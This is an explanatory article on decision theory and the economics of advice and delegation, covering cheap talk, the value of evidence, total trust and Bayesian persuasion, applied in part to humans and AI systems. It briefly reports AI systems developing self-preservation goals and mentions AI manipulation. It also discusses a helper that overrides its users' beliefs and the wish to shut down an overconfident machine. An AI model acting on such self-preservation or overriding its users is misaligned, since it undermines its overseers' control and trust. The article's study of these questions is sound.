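# Delegation and advice between agents with shared or conflicting values

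## What are advice and delegation, and when do two parties' values match?

Advice and delegation are two ways for a decision-maker to use another party's knowledge or abilities. Economists study both in firms and governments. Philosophers ask when a person ought to defer to someone else's judgement. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, ask the same questions about humans and machines.

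Take a patient in chronic pain and a doctor who understands the available drugs far better than he does. The patient has the power to decide, which makes him the decision-maker (economists say "principal"). He can do four things with the doctor's knowledge:

- He can ignore it and choose a treatment on what he already knows.
- He can listen. The doctor recommends a dose, and he then takes whatever dose he likes.
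- He can delegate within limits, for instance by letting the doctor set any dose below a ceiling.
- He can delegate fully and take whatever she prescribes.

The doctor is an adviser if she only recommends a dose and a delegate if she chooses it. The set of doses she may choose from is her discretion. Her recommendations are cheap talk if she gives up nothing by making them, they bind nobody, and the patient cannot verify them.

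If the patient would take every recommended dose anyway, advice and delegation lead to the same dose. They differ when he would like to correct the recommendation, because under delegation he has given up that power in advance. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) makes this point for choices on a continuous scale, such as a dose, where the loss grows with the distance from the best action. Any difference between the two parties' preferences or beliefs then leaves the decision-maker willing to override the adviser's recommendation.

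Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, give the usual reasons to delegate: the delegate may have greater abilities, better knowledge, or time that is worth less elsewhere. A decision-maker who dictates every step gains none of these benefits, so a useful delegate needs some discretion, but that discretion also lets a delegate with other goals do harm.

### Values, beliefs and available actions

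People often delegate to parties with different values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) mentions financial advisers, who charge fees their clients would rather not pay, and doctors, who spend less time on each case than the patient would like. In these cases, the delegate's competence outweighs the conflict. To say when this happens, one has to separate three ways two parties can differ, and expected utility theory gives a clean way to do so.

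In that theory a chooser gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much he values it. For each available action, he multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability under that action and adds up the results. A rational chooser takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose the patient assigns a utility of 100 to taking a new drug that works, 0 to taking a new drug that fails, and 60 to staying on his old one. The new drug's expected utility is 100 times the probability that it works, so he should switch if that probability is above 0.6. He thinks it is 0.5. The doctor assigns the same utilities but has read the trials and thinks the probability is 0.8. They disagree about whether he should switch because their beliefs differ, even though their values match.

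Now suppose both put the probability at 0.8, but the patient values the old drug at 85 because it lets him think clearly at work, while the doctor still values it at 60. The new drug scores 80 for both. As before, she wants him to switch and he doesn't want to, but this time they disagree because their values differ.

The last difference is in what each party can do. The doctor can prescribe drugs that the patient cannot buy. Herrmann and colleagues call this reach, and they point out that it affects which situations arise as well as which options are available. An AI system with greater abilities than its user may enter situations the user would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, and may have options there that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation. Comparing how well the two parties would handle the same choice therefore misses part of what delegation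 changes.

People often ask for advice only because the adviser's beliefs differ from their own, but they have reason to be suspicious if the adviser's values differ. These two differences can look the same to the person asking. For example, a patient who hears "take the new drug" cannot tell whether the doctor is well read or is paid by the manufacturer.

Differences in belief can also cause problems even when values don't differ. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal who knows how the world works and an agent who acts on a wrong model of it. The agent evaluates every offer of payment using the wrong probabilities, so a contract that should produce the right behaviour may not. The paper proposes that the principal make some offers to learn about the agent's model from its responses, then compute the cheapest contract that works given that model.

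*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) goes further and argues that unequal information is the main driver of alignment problems, because a difference in values is by itself neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. This is right about much of the doctor's case, since a patient who saw everything she sees could pick the dose himself. It fits less well when the parties differ in what they can do. A patient who knew all about a surgeon's motives would still depend on him for an operation that nobody else can perform.

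### An example with numbers

Economists usually study advice with a model from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), in which a better-informed party sends a message and the other party then acts. In its simplest version, one number represents what is true and another represents what to do. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes it as follows.

The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser sees it. The decision-maker chooses an action *a*. His best action equals the state, and he loses the square of his error, (θ − *a*)². The adviser wants the action to be higher than the decision-maker's best by a fixed amount *b*, her bias, so she loses (θ + *b* − *a*)².

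In the doctor example, θ is the best dose for the patient, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* is how much more than that the doctor prefers to give. If θ is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the doctor wants a dose of 0.5. At that dose, the patient loses 0.01 and the doctor loses nothing.

What happens if the patient ignores her? His average loss from any action *a* is the variance of the state plus the squared distance between *a* and the state's mean:

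E[(θ − *a*)²] = 1/12 + (*a* − 1/2)²

The second term is zero at *a* = 0.5, so that is his best choice, and his average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. Any procedure that uses the adviser helps him only if its average loss is lower than this.

Blume and colleagues note that the decision-maker's expected loss after a message equals the remaining variance of θ, so information lowers the loss by reducing that variance. If he learned for certain only whether θ lies in the upper or the lower half, he would choose 0.75 or 0.25, and his expected loss would be 1/48, a quarter of what it was without the information. A biased adviser might not tell him this truthfully.

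The adviser is also worse off when the decision-maker is uninformed. If he chooses 0.5 without knowing the state, her average loss is 1/12 + *b*². If he knew the state and chose his own best action, she would lose only *b*². His ignorance therefore adds 1/12 to her average loss, the same amount it adds to his, so two parties can both want some information to be shared even if they never agree on the best action.

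The same notation covers the four relations between values that matter for choosing a procedure. Payoffs here are losses with the sign reversed.

| Relation | Adviser's payoff | In the surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | −(θ − *a*)² | The doctor wants the dose that is best for the patient |
| Constant bias | −(θ + *b* − *a*)² | The doctor wants every dose higher by *b* |
| Directly opposed | (θ − *a*)² | An impostor wants the dose to be as wrong as possible |
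| Unknown | One of the above, with some probability for each | The patient has never met the doctor |

In the last row, the decision-maker relies on an alignment probability, which is his probability that the other party shares his values. The standard economic models mostly omit this case. Herrmann and colleagues object that classic models of delegation assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which they consider unrealistic for AI systems.

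Two parties' values match, or are identical, in the sense used here when both rank the same outcomes, and gambles over them, in the same way. Two heirs who both want to own the family house have the same taste but conflicting values, because they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. The match need only cover what is at stake, so a doctor and a patient can disagree about politics and still have identical values about the dose.

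### Who fills which role, and how well they reason

Either party can be a human or an AI system. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease and then decides whether to sign is a decision-maker with an AI adviser. If she lets an AI agent negotiate and sign the lease, the agent is her delegate.

The roles reverse when the AI system is the one that can act. An agent with access to a company's files can ask an employee before it deletes anything, which makes the employee the adviser. It can also defer, which means leaving the final decision to the employee even though it could act itself. Knowledge may be split between them, as when the agent knows what is in the files but only the employee knows which ones the company needs.

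So far everyone has chosen the action that is best by their own values and beliefs, but real decision-makers often don't. Bounded rationality means choosing with limited time, attention or computing power, and so sometimes choosing wrongly by one's own values. For example, a patient with ten minutes to read the leaflets might pick a drug he would have rejected after an hour. A partly rational person chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not reliably, or reliably only in some situations. He might pick the better of two drugs eight times in ten, or judge pain well and small risks badly. One person can fit both descriptions, because bounded rationality is a cause of mistakes and partial rationality is a pattern in the choices.

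Some behaviour may not fit any set of values. Korinek and Balwit observe that people pursue several conflicting values, that the tension between them shifts over time, and that this can produce choices no utility function would generate. An AI system that tries to infer a person's goals from her actions has to account for such choices.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, though they acknowledge that humans and neural networks fall short of this. They defend the assumption partly as a lower bound. If broad delegation requires near-perfect alignment even between two transparent, rational parties, then delegating to opaque systems can only be harder. This argument is persuasive for flaws in the delegate but less so for flaws in the decision-maker, because the model's alternative to delegating is a person who chooses correctly given what she believes.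 Someone who often chooses wrongly gains less from keeping the decision, so she may do better with an imperfect delegate.

### AI alignment and the principal-agent problem

In a principal-agent problem, one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has its own goals and, usually, information the principal lacks. The textbook case is an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports that economists see AI alignment as a principal-agent problem with two kinds of "agency costs": what the principal loses because the agent's behaviour differs from her goals, and what she spends on structuring and monitoring its work.

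*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists several methods that alignment researchers have based on this economics, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine shares a human's objective but has to learn from the human what that objective is.

But economists, as Korinek and Balwit describe them, take both parties' goals as given and ask which rewards and penalties will get the agent to act as the other party wants. Alignment researchers ask which goals to give the agent. An employer cannot change an employee's dislike of hard work, but a developer can try to train a system towards other goals. This can fail if people misjudge what they want, if they convey it badly to the system, or if the system turns a well-conveyed goal into the wrong actions.

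Pay and punishment may have no effect on an AI system. They work only if the agent wants something the principal can grant or withhold, and somebody can enforce the contract.

Korinek and Balwit do not think the difference is fundamental. Parents and military leaders also shape the goals of the people they are responsible for, and programmers often have to work around software they cannot change, much as an employer uses a bonus to work around laziness. Since goals determine actions, they argue, changing an agent's goals can produce the same behaviour as changing its incentives. That may well be true, but a change in goals is harder to check, because a developer cannot simply look and see whether training produced the goal she intended, whereas an employer knows what bonus she has offered.

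Shaping goals also runs into a problem economists have long recognised, which is that no contract covers everything. A complete contract would specify the right behaviour for every possible state of the world. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), the equivalent for a language model would be a reward function that correctly scores every possible output for every input, which nobody can write because there are too many possible outcomes to list. Training on an incomplete reward leaves some cases uncovered, as an employment contract does.

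*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) concludes that custom reward signals are not enough, since they have not stopped AI systems from developing self-preservation goals, and calls for the tools of social science instead. This failure is a good reason not to rely on reward signals alone, but it is weak evidence that incentives would work better with systems whose wants are uncertain.

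The models of advice and of delegation within limits avoid part of this dispute because they contain no payments. In the uniform example, the decision-maker can only choose how to respond to a message or which actions to permit, and he can do either whether the other party is a doctor or an AI system. Limits on a delegate must hold, however. The model assumes that a delegate permitted to go up to 0.6 cannot choose 0.7. A pharmacist can enforce that limit on a doctor, but someone has to build a mechanism to enforce it on a capable AI system.

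## If values match, should the better-informed party decide?

Suppose the doctor and the patient have identical values about the drug, and she has read the trials but he has not. A theorem about the value of evidence supports letting her decide, but only under an assumption about her beliefs that shared values do not guarantee.

### Why free information does not hurt on average

As before, the utilities are 100 if the new drug works, 0 if it fails, and 60 for the old drug. The patient thinks the new drug has a 0.5 chance of working and that the trials are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. He expects that reading favourable trials would raise his estimate to 0.8 and reading unfavourable ones would lower it to 0.2.

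If he chooses now, he stays on the old drug and gets 60. If he reads the trials first, he switches after favourable results, which is worth 80, and stays on the old drug after unfavourable ones, which is worth 60. His average is then 70, so reading the trials is worth 10 to him.

This works for any choice. Someone who chooses before seeing the evidence must pick one action to cover every possible result. Someone who chooses afterwards can pick the best action for each result, and he is still free to pick the same one every time, so on average he cannot do worse. To put this in symbols, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability of result *k* multiplied by the expected utility of action *j* given that result. Then

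Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

The left side is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing before seeing it. They are equal if the same action is best whatever the result, for instance if even favourable trials would leave the new drug's chance below 0.6.

The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage.

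The doctor could read the trials instead of the patient. If she shares his values, and her probabilities are the ones he would have after seeing all her evidence as well as his own, she makes the choice he would have made. Letting her decide is therefore also worth 70 to him on average, though the new drug still fails one time in five after favourable trials.

Good's proof assumes that the evidence takes no money or effort to gather and that learning it doesn't change what the actions are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Finding out who the villain is would spoil the novel, so he reasonably prefers to choose without knowing. Delegation avoids this problem, since a friend who has read the novel can choose for him without giving away the plot.

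The proof also fails if someone else predicts whether the chooser will look at the evidence and sets the payoffs accordingly. Delegation can have the same problem. A car dealer might quote a higher price to a buyer who sends an expert, and the expert's knowledge may not make up for the increase.

Good's theorem also assumes that the chooser has exact probabilities. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that, under the plausible decision theories for imprecise beliefs, the theorem does not carry over to people who have such beliefs, such as someone who can only put the chance of rain between 30% and 60%.

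### What separates advice from delegation when values match

Under the same conditions, the patient gets the same treatment whether the doctor decides or recommends. She recommends the new drug only if the trials are favourable, so when the patient hears "take the new drug", he infers that they were, updates his probability to 0.8 and agrees. She has no reason to mislead him, because a worse choice for him is also worse by her values. She doesn't need to explain the trials, because he learns everything that matters for the choice from her recommendation.

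The two procedures can still differ because talking takes time, delays decisions and uses up attention. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory, an economic theory of such situations. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. The theory covers who should know what, who should decide what, and which rules they should follow.

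These questions matter most when each party knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the best dose is the sum of two independent parts. The doctor knows the first, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and the patient knows the second, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. As before, the loss is the square of the error.

| Who decides | What they know | Average loss |
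| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | His own part | 0.053 |
| Doctor | Her own part | 0.003 |
| Either | Both parts | 0 |

If the doctor and patient cannot talk, the doctor should decide, because not knowing what he knows does little harm. If talking is no burden, it doesn't matter who decides. If talking is possible but burdensome, the doctor should ask the patient a question only if the burden is less than 0.003, whereas the patient, if he decides, should accept a burden of up to 0.053 to hear from her.

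Prat and Garicano, in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, survey research that explains organisations as responses to limits on how much information their members can take in. For example, a manager may let a loyal expert decide just to save the time it would take to listen to the expert's advice. They note that economists have developed this line of research less than the theory of employees with conflicting goals.

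### An overconfident adviser

Shared values are not always enough. For example, an adviser and a decision-maker might both want to win as much money as possible. A bet pays 1 if the adviser's prediction is right and costs 4 if it is wrong. She is 95% sure, but the decision-maker knows from her record that when she is this sure, she is right 70% of the time.

- The adviser expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = +0.75, so she would accept.
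- The decision-maker expects 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 4 = −0.50, so he would decline.

He expects to lose 0.50 if he delegates, but he loses nothing if he asks her how sure she is, discounts her answer and declines. So advice and delegation can lead to different results even when both parties want exactly the same thing and talking is free.

Her overconfidence matters only for some stakes. Both want to accept if a wrong prediction costs 2 and to decline if it costs 20. They disagree when the cost is between about 2.3 and 19, where she takes bets that he expects to lose money on.

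The value-of-information argument here supports listening to her but not delegating to her, because her probability is not the one he would have if he knew everything she knows. Her "95%" is free evidence, which he may read as 70%. Hearing it before he decides cannot lower his expected payoff.

The example assumes he knows her record. If he is wrong about it, and she really is right 95% of the time, he turns down a bet worth 0.75.

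### Total trust

So which beliefs must an adviser have before a decision-maker with the same values should hand over any decision whatever? Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, answer this exactly. They prove that he is willing to do so if and only if he "totally trusts" her, which they define as follows:

E<sub>π</sub>[*X* | E(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*

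Here π stands for the decision-maker's probabilities and E<sub>π</sub> for the expectations he forms with them. E(*X*) is the expert's estimate of *X*, which the decision-maker may not know. The formula means that if he learned only that her estimate of *X* is at least *t*, his own estimate would be at least *t* too. *X* might be tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres or the profit from an investment. For a yes-or-no question, *X* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so an estimate of *X* is a probability.

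The overconfident adviser fails this test. He learns that her probability is at least 0.95, and his own goes only to 0.70.

For any such failure, there is a decision he would not want to hand over to her. Suppose that, on learning that her estimate of *X* is at least *t*, he would estimate it at less than *t*. Suppose also that they must choose between *X* and a fixed sum just below *t*. She takes *X* whenever her estimate is at least *t*, but in those cases he would rather have the sum. The bet above has this form, because accepting it amounts to giving up a sure 4 for a ticket that pays 5 if she is right.

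The proof of the other direction is simple with two options, A and B. She picks A when she estimates that A's value minus B's is at least zero. If he totally trusts her, then on learning that she picked A, he also expects A to be at least as good as B, and likewise if she picks B. He therefore expects letting her choose to be at least as good as settling on either option himself. Dorst and colleagues extend the proof to any finite number of options.

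### Why total trust is weaker than copying the expert

Reflection, as philosophers call it, is an older and more demanding idea of deference: you should adopt the expert's probabilities as your own when you learn them. This is a problem if the expert is modest, which Dorst and colleagues define as being less than certain that her opinions are the ones that deserve deference.

In one of their examples, a decision-maker is split 50-50 between two possibilities, A and B. If A is true, the expert is 90% confident of A. If B is true, she is 80% confident of B. If he learns that she is 90% confident of A, he should become certain of A, because she has that confidence only when A is true. Copying her 90% would be a mistake, so he does not reflect her. But he should still prefer her choices to the ones he would make at 50-50, because she is closer to the truth either way, and in this sense he totally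 trusts her.

Some philosophers repair Reflection by having him adopt the opinions she would hold if she learned that her own opinions were the expert's. This rule is too permissive. In a changed version of the example, she is 80% confident of B if A is true, and 80% confident of A if B is true, so she loses every even-money bet. She still qualifies as someone to defer to under the repaired rule, because learning that her opinions were the expert's would correct them, but she doesn't qualify under total trust.

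You can trust an expert without copying her opinions, even when she has no doubts about herself. *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster, and a listener who initially thinks there is a 40% chance of rain.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1/15 | Always |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | Never |

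Alice is slightly overconfident when she says 75%. But it rains on 75% of all the days when she says 75% or more, so the listener still trusts her. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. If he decides alone, he doesn't buy it and gains nothing. If Alice decides for him, she buys when her forecast is 75% or 100%, and he gains 1.2 cents on average. If he hears her forecast and then decides, he buys only when it is 100% and gains about 1.9 cents on average.

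Delegating a decision to an expert can be better than ignoring her but worse than listening to her advice and deciding yourself. Dorst and colleagues compare delegation only with deciding on what you already believe, so their theorem does not imply that delegation beats advice.

An underconfident adviser can be worth delegating to. Herrmann and colleagues imagine someone who starts at 50% for rain. She would become certain of rain on learning that her adviser's probability is 60%, and certain of dry weather on learning that it is 40%. She should let the adviser decide any single bet on rain for her, because its choices are never worse than her uninformed ones. But if she learned first that its probability was 60%, she would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, which the adviser would refuse to buy.

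### How much universal delegation requires

Total trust requires trusting the expert's estimates of every quantity, not just her probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer in which the decision-maker follows the expert on every proposition, and even on every conditional probability, in the way a weaker version of the principle demands. He gives three possible states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble pays 29, −3 and −13 in those states respectively. The gamble is worth taking under every set of probabilities he thinks the expert might have, so he knows she will take it. But by his own probabilities it is worth −0.26.

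They also show that a decision-maker totally trusts an expert if and only if he expects her estimates to be more accurate than his own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if anyone who wants a good score should report their honest estimate. In one of their examples, the expert has a better expected Brier score, a standard measure based on squared error, on every proposition, and the decision-maker still should not trust her. So an adviser's good track record on one scoring rule does not justify handing over every decision to her.

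Herrmann and colleagues, who restate the theorem for a human and an AI system with the same values, say that total trust is rarely satisfied in practice. That seems right for delegating every decision, and the requirements are even stricter if values differ. But most people want to delegate only certain kinds of decision. Dorst and colleagues point out that we defer to a forecaster about the weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The definition of total trust can be restricted to such a domain. Dorst and colleagues proved that trust about one quantity still matches expected accuracy about that quantity, but they only conjectured that trust within a domain is always enough to justify delegating the decisions in it.

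### Whose beliefs should a helper use?

So far the decision-maker has chosen whether to rely on the adviser's beliefs. A helpful AI system that can act on its own faces a similar choice from the adviser's position. If it knows exactly what its user values, should it pursue those values using its own beliefs about the world or the user's?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues for the user's beliefs in *Policy Alignment* (2018), an essay that first called the idea "policy approval". He contrasts it with value learning, in which a machine works out what a person values and then pursues it by its own lights. If *U* is the user's utility, the two helpers choose the action *a* that maximises:

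- Value learning: E<sub>helper</sub>[*U* | *a*]
- Policy alignment: E<sub>user</sub>[*U* | the helper does *a* when its evidence and beliefs are *e*]

One of his arguments is that choices alone do not distinguish a person's beliefs from her values. Someone who ignores the possibility that love isn't real may think it extremely unlikely, or may not care what happens if it is true. Both explanations predict the same choices. A value learner has to separate her beliefs from her values before it can replace her beliefs with its own, whereas a policy-aligned helper needs only the combination of the two.

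In Demski's clearest example, the helper expects a plan to go very well by human values, humans expect it to go very badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. The value learner carries out the plan, while the policy-aligned helper does not. Demski thinks the policy-aligned helper is correct, because people have no reason to want a machine to act on beliefs they have good reason to consider unreliable.

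If the overconfident adviser is policy-aligned and 95% sure, it asks what its user would expect to gain from the policy "accept such bets when you are 95% sure". If the user thinks it is right 70% of the time in such cases, the expected gain is −0.50, so it declines. Alice, following the same rule, would refuse the 72-cent ticket on her 75% days. Because the helper applies the user's correction itself, the user gets the benefit of hearing its advice without having to be there.

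One commenter on the essay raised the case of a helper that really does know better. It has worked out the winning lottery numbers by a very complex simulation but cannot explain how. The user doesn't know this and would disapprove of buying a ticket, but surely a good helper would buy it anyway.

Demski replies that the answer depends on what the user thinks of the helper's record. If she considers it reliable about lottery numbers, she will approve of a policy of buying when it is sure, so it buys the ticket. More generally, the helper may use any beliefs she trusts more than her own, or would trust more under conditions it can check. She needs very little trust here. If a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, she should approve as long as she thinks the helper's claim has more than two chances in a million of being right. If the helper wanted to stake $500,000 of her savings on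 the same prize, she would have to think the claim had more than one chance in two.

This reply does not cover a user who is wrong about the helper. If the helper is reliable but she is convinced that it isn't, Demski's rule makes her worse off. The commenter concluded that using the user's beliefs is at most a practical precaution, and that a machine that maximised the right utility function well would be fine. Demski doesn't necessarily object to that standard, but in his sense a machine is aligned only if it can explain, in a way people understand, why its beliefs must be right. A machine that merely happened to have true beliefs would give people no reason to trust it, and they might reasonably think it overconfident and want to shut it down. The commenter would be happy with that machine even if it could explain nothing, but doubts that anyone can build one in practice.

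The same commenter raised the possibility that the helper explains its plan and the user then approves it. That is often the best outcome, but it lets the helper change the beliefs it is supposed to follow, which makes manipulation possible. Another commenter doubted that his own probabilities were worth preserving, since better philosophical arguments might change them completely. Demski answers that a user who knows she is confused would want the helper to look for such arguments, though he is not sure this settles the matter.

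A third suggestion was to let the helper use its own beliefs but ask for clarification whenever its choice differs too much from what the user would approve. This looks like the best of the proposals when asking takes little time or effort, because the two have most to learn from each other when they disagree widely. It gives no guidance in Demski's original example, where there is no time to ask. In that case, his rule is safer if a wrong action would do more damage than a missed opportunity. If doing nothing is more dangerous, as it can be for a doctor with an unconscious patient, the user should decide beforehand which of the helper's judgements she trusts it to act on.

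## What is advice worth when the adviser wants something else?

So far the doctor has wanted the best dose for the patient. Suppose instead she wants every dose to be 0.05 higher than the best one, and he knows this. In the earlier example with doses from 0 to 1, if he ignores her, he takes 0.5 and loses 0.0833 on average.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a decision-maker can learn something from cheap talk by an adviser who wants something else, but only if the adviser's messages are vague.

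### Why full honesty does not last

Suppose the doctor always reports the best dose and the patient always takes it. When the best dose is 0.40, he takes 0.40 but she wants him to take 0.45, so she would do better to report 0.45. If he expects this and subtracts 0.05 from her report, she would do better to report 0.50. However much he subtracts, she gains by adding 0.05 more than that.

Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a situation where neither party would gain by changing only their own behaviour. Full honesty is not an equilibrium here, nor is any code that would let him work out the exact dose, because she would always use the code for a slightly higher one.

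This depends on her being able to exaggerate slightly. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. When the state is 0, an honest adviser gets an action 3/16 below the one she wants. If she claims that the state is 1/4, she gets an action only 1/16 too high, so she lies. With a bias below 1/8, the lie would leave the action further from the one she wants than honesty would, so she would tell the truth.

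### Why vague messages survive

Now suppose the doctor says only "low" or "high", and the patient takes 0.2 when he hears "low" and 0.7 when he hears "high". She can no longer exaggerate slightly. She chooses the word that leads to the dose closer to the one she wants, so she says "low" when she wants less than 0.45, which is when the best dose is below 0.4. His responses also make sense, because 0.2 is the middle of the range from 0 to 0.4 and 0.7 is the middle of the range from 0.4 to 1. Neither would gain by changing what they do, so this is an equilibrium.

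If the best dose is exactly 0.4, she is indifferent between the two messages. This indifference determines where every boundary has to be. Take two neighbouring ranges, the lower one of length *L* and the upper one of length *L*′. He takes the middle of whichever range she names, so the two doses are *L*/2 below the boundary and *L*′/2 above it. At the boundary she wants a dose *b* above it, and she is indifferent if that is equally far from both:

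*L*/2 + *b* = *L*′/2 − *b*, so *L*′ = *L* + 4*b*

Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it, or 0.2 longer when the bias is 0.05. If there are three messages and the shortest range has length *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1, so *x* is about 0.133.

| Message | Best dose for the patient | Dose he takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Medium" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
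| "High" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

When an adviser is biased toward high recommendations, her low message is the most precise because it goes against her bias. For example, a doctor who likes high doses is more believable when she recommends a low one.

Four messages are impossible because the upper three ranges would have to be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 longer than the lowest, and these differences alone add up to more than 1. In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

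Within a range of length *L*, the patient's average loss is *L*²/12, and the best dose falls in that range with probability *L*. His overall average loss is therefore the sum of the cubed lengths, divided by 12. With three messages, this is about 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 without her advice, so her advice removes about four fifths of his loss.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Patient's average loss |
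| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |

With two messages, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2*b*, which reaches zero when the bias *b* is 0.25. The doctor would then say "high" whatever the best dose was, so the patient would learn nothing from it.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the states into ranges in this way, for a much wider class of preferences than those in this example. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

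The doctor's average loss is again the patient's plus *b*², so with three messages she loses about 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if the patient knew the exact dose. He cannot close this gap by promising to follow her advice, because in a cheap-talk model, unlike under delegation, he always picks the dose that looks best to him after hearing her.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Besides the equilibrium with three messages, there is one with two, and there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which she talks at random and he ignores her. Neither can gain by changing their behavior alone, because he ignores whatever she says and her messages contain no useful information.

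The doctor and the patient both prefer three messages, and Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel later made another argument for this conclusion, which Wolitzky describes. Since the doctor is known to like high doses, the patient should believe her if she admits that the best dose is 0. A reasonable equilibrium should therefore not leave her wishing she could admit it.

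When the best dose is 0, the adviser wants the patient to take 0.05. He takes 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two messages, so in both cases she would rather admit the truth and have him take 0. With three messages he takes 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so only the three-message equilibrium passes the test.

### Other conflicts of interest

If the adviser's payoff is the exact opposite of the decision-maker's, no message can help the decision-maker. The same is true if the adviser always wants the highest possible action, since she would send whichever message produced it.

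An adviser who cares only about making a sale can still give useful advice if she has more than one thing to sell. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will buy at most one. Each good, like the buyer's alternative to buying, is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to him. The seller doesn't mind which good he buys, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. The better good is worth 2/3 on average, so naming it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too.

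Wolitzky questions how robust this is. If the seller earned slightly more on one good, she would be tempted to recommend it every time.

An unreliable channel can also make talk more informative, as Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in a survey of theory and experiments. Suppose the adviser is a job candidate who is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate wants the employer to recognise her. A weak candidate most wants the employer to stay unsure, but she would rather pass for strong than be recognised as weak. If messages always arrive, the employer learns nothing, because weak candidates copy strong ones.

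Now suppose the candidate can send a message only by a pigeon that gets lost half the time. In equilibrium, strong candidates send the pigeon and weak ones don't. If it arrives, the employer knows that the candidate is strong. If it doesn't, there is still a one-in-three chance that she is strong, so he stays cautious, which is what the weak candidate wants. Both sides do better on average than they would with a reliable pigeon.

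### An adviser who can commit in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to study an adviser who can commit, before learning anything, to a rule about what she will reveal.

The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for every correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so if the judge learns nothing, she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

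The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees such a result, she puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50%, which leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, and a very slightly more accurate investigation would make her prefer to. So she convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

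| What the prosecutor can do | Conviction rate | Judge's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn the truth, then say whatever he likes | 0% | 0.7 |
| Commit to revealing everything | 30% | 1 |
| Commit to the investigation that suits him best | 60% | 0.7 |

In the top row, the adviser would always use whichever word led to more convictions, so the judge ignores him. If he can commit, the conviction rate rises from 0% to 60%, but the judge gains nothing. This is because he makes a result that points to guilt just convincing enough for her to convict, so she does no better by following it than by acquitting everyone.

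Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that the prosecutor gains because the judge would have acquitted anyway, so a result that points to innocence does him no harm. More generally, they find that an adviser benefits from such an investigation if the decision-maker would not already do what he wants and a small change in her beliefs would not change her decision.

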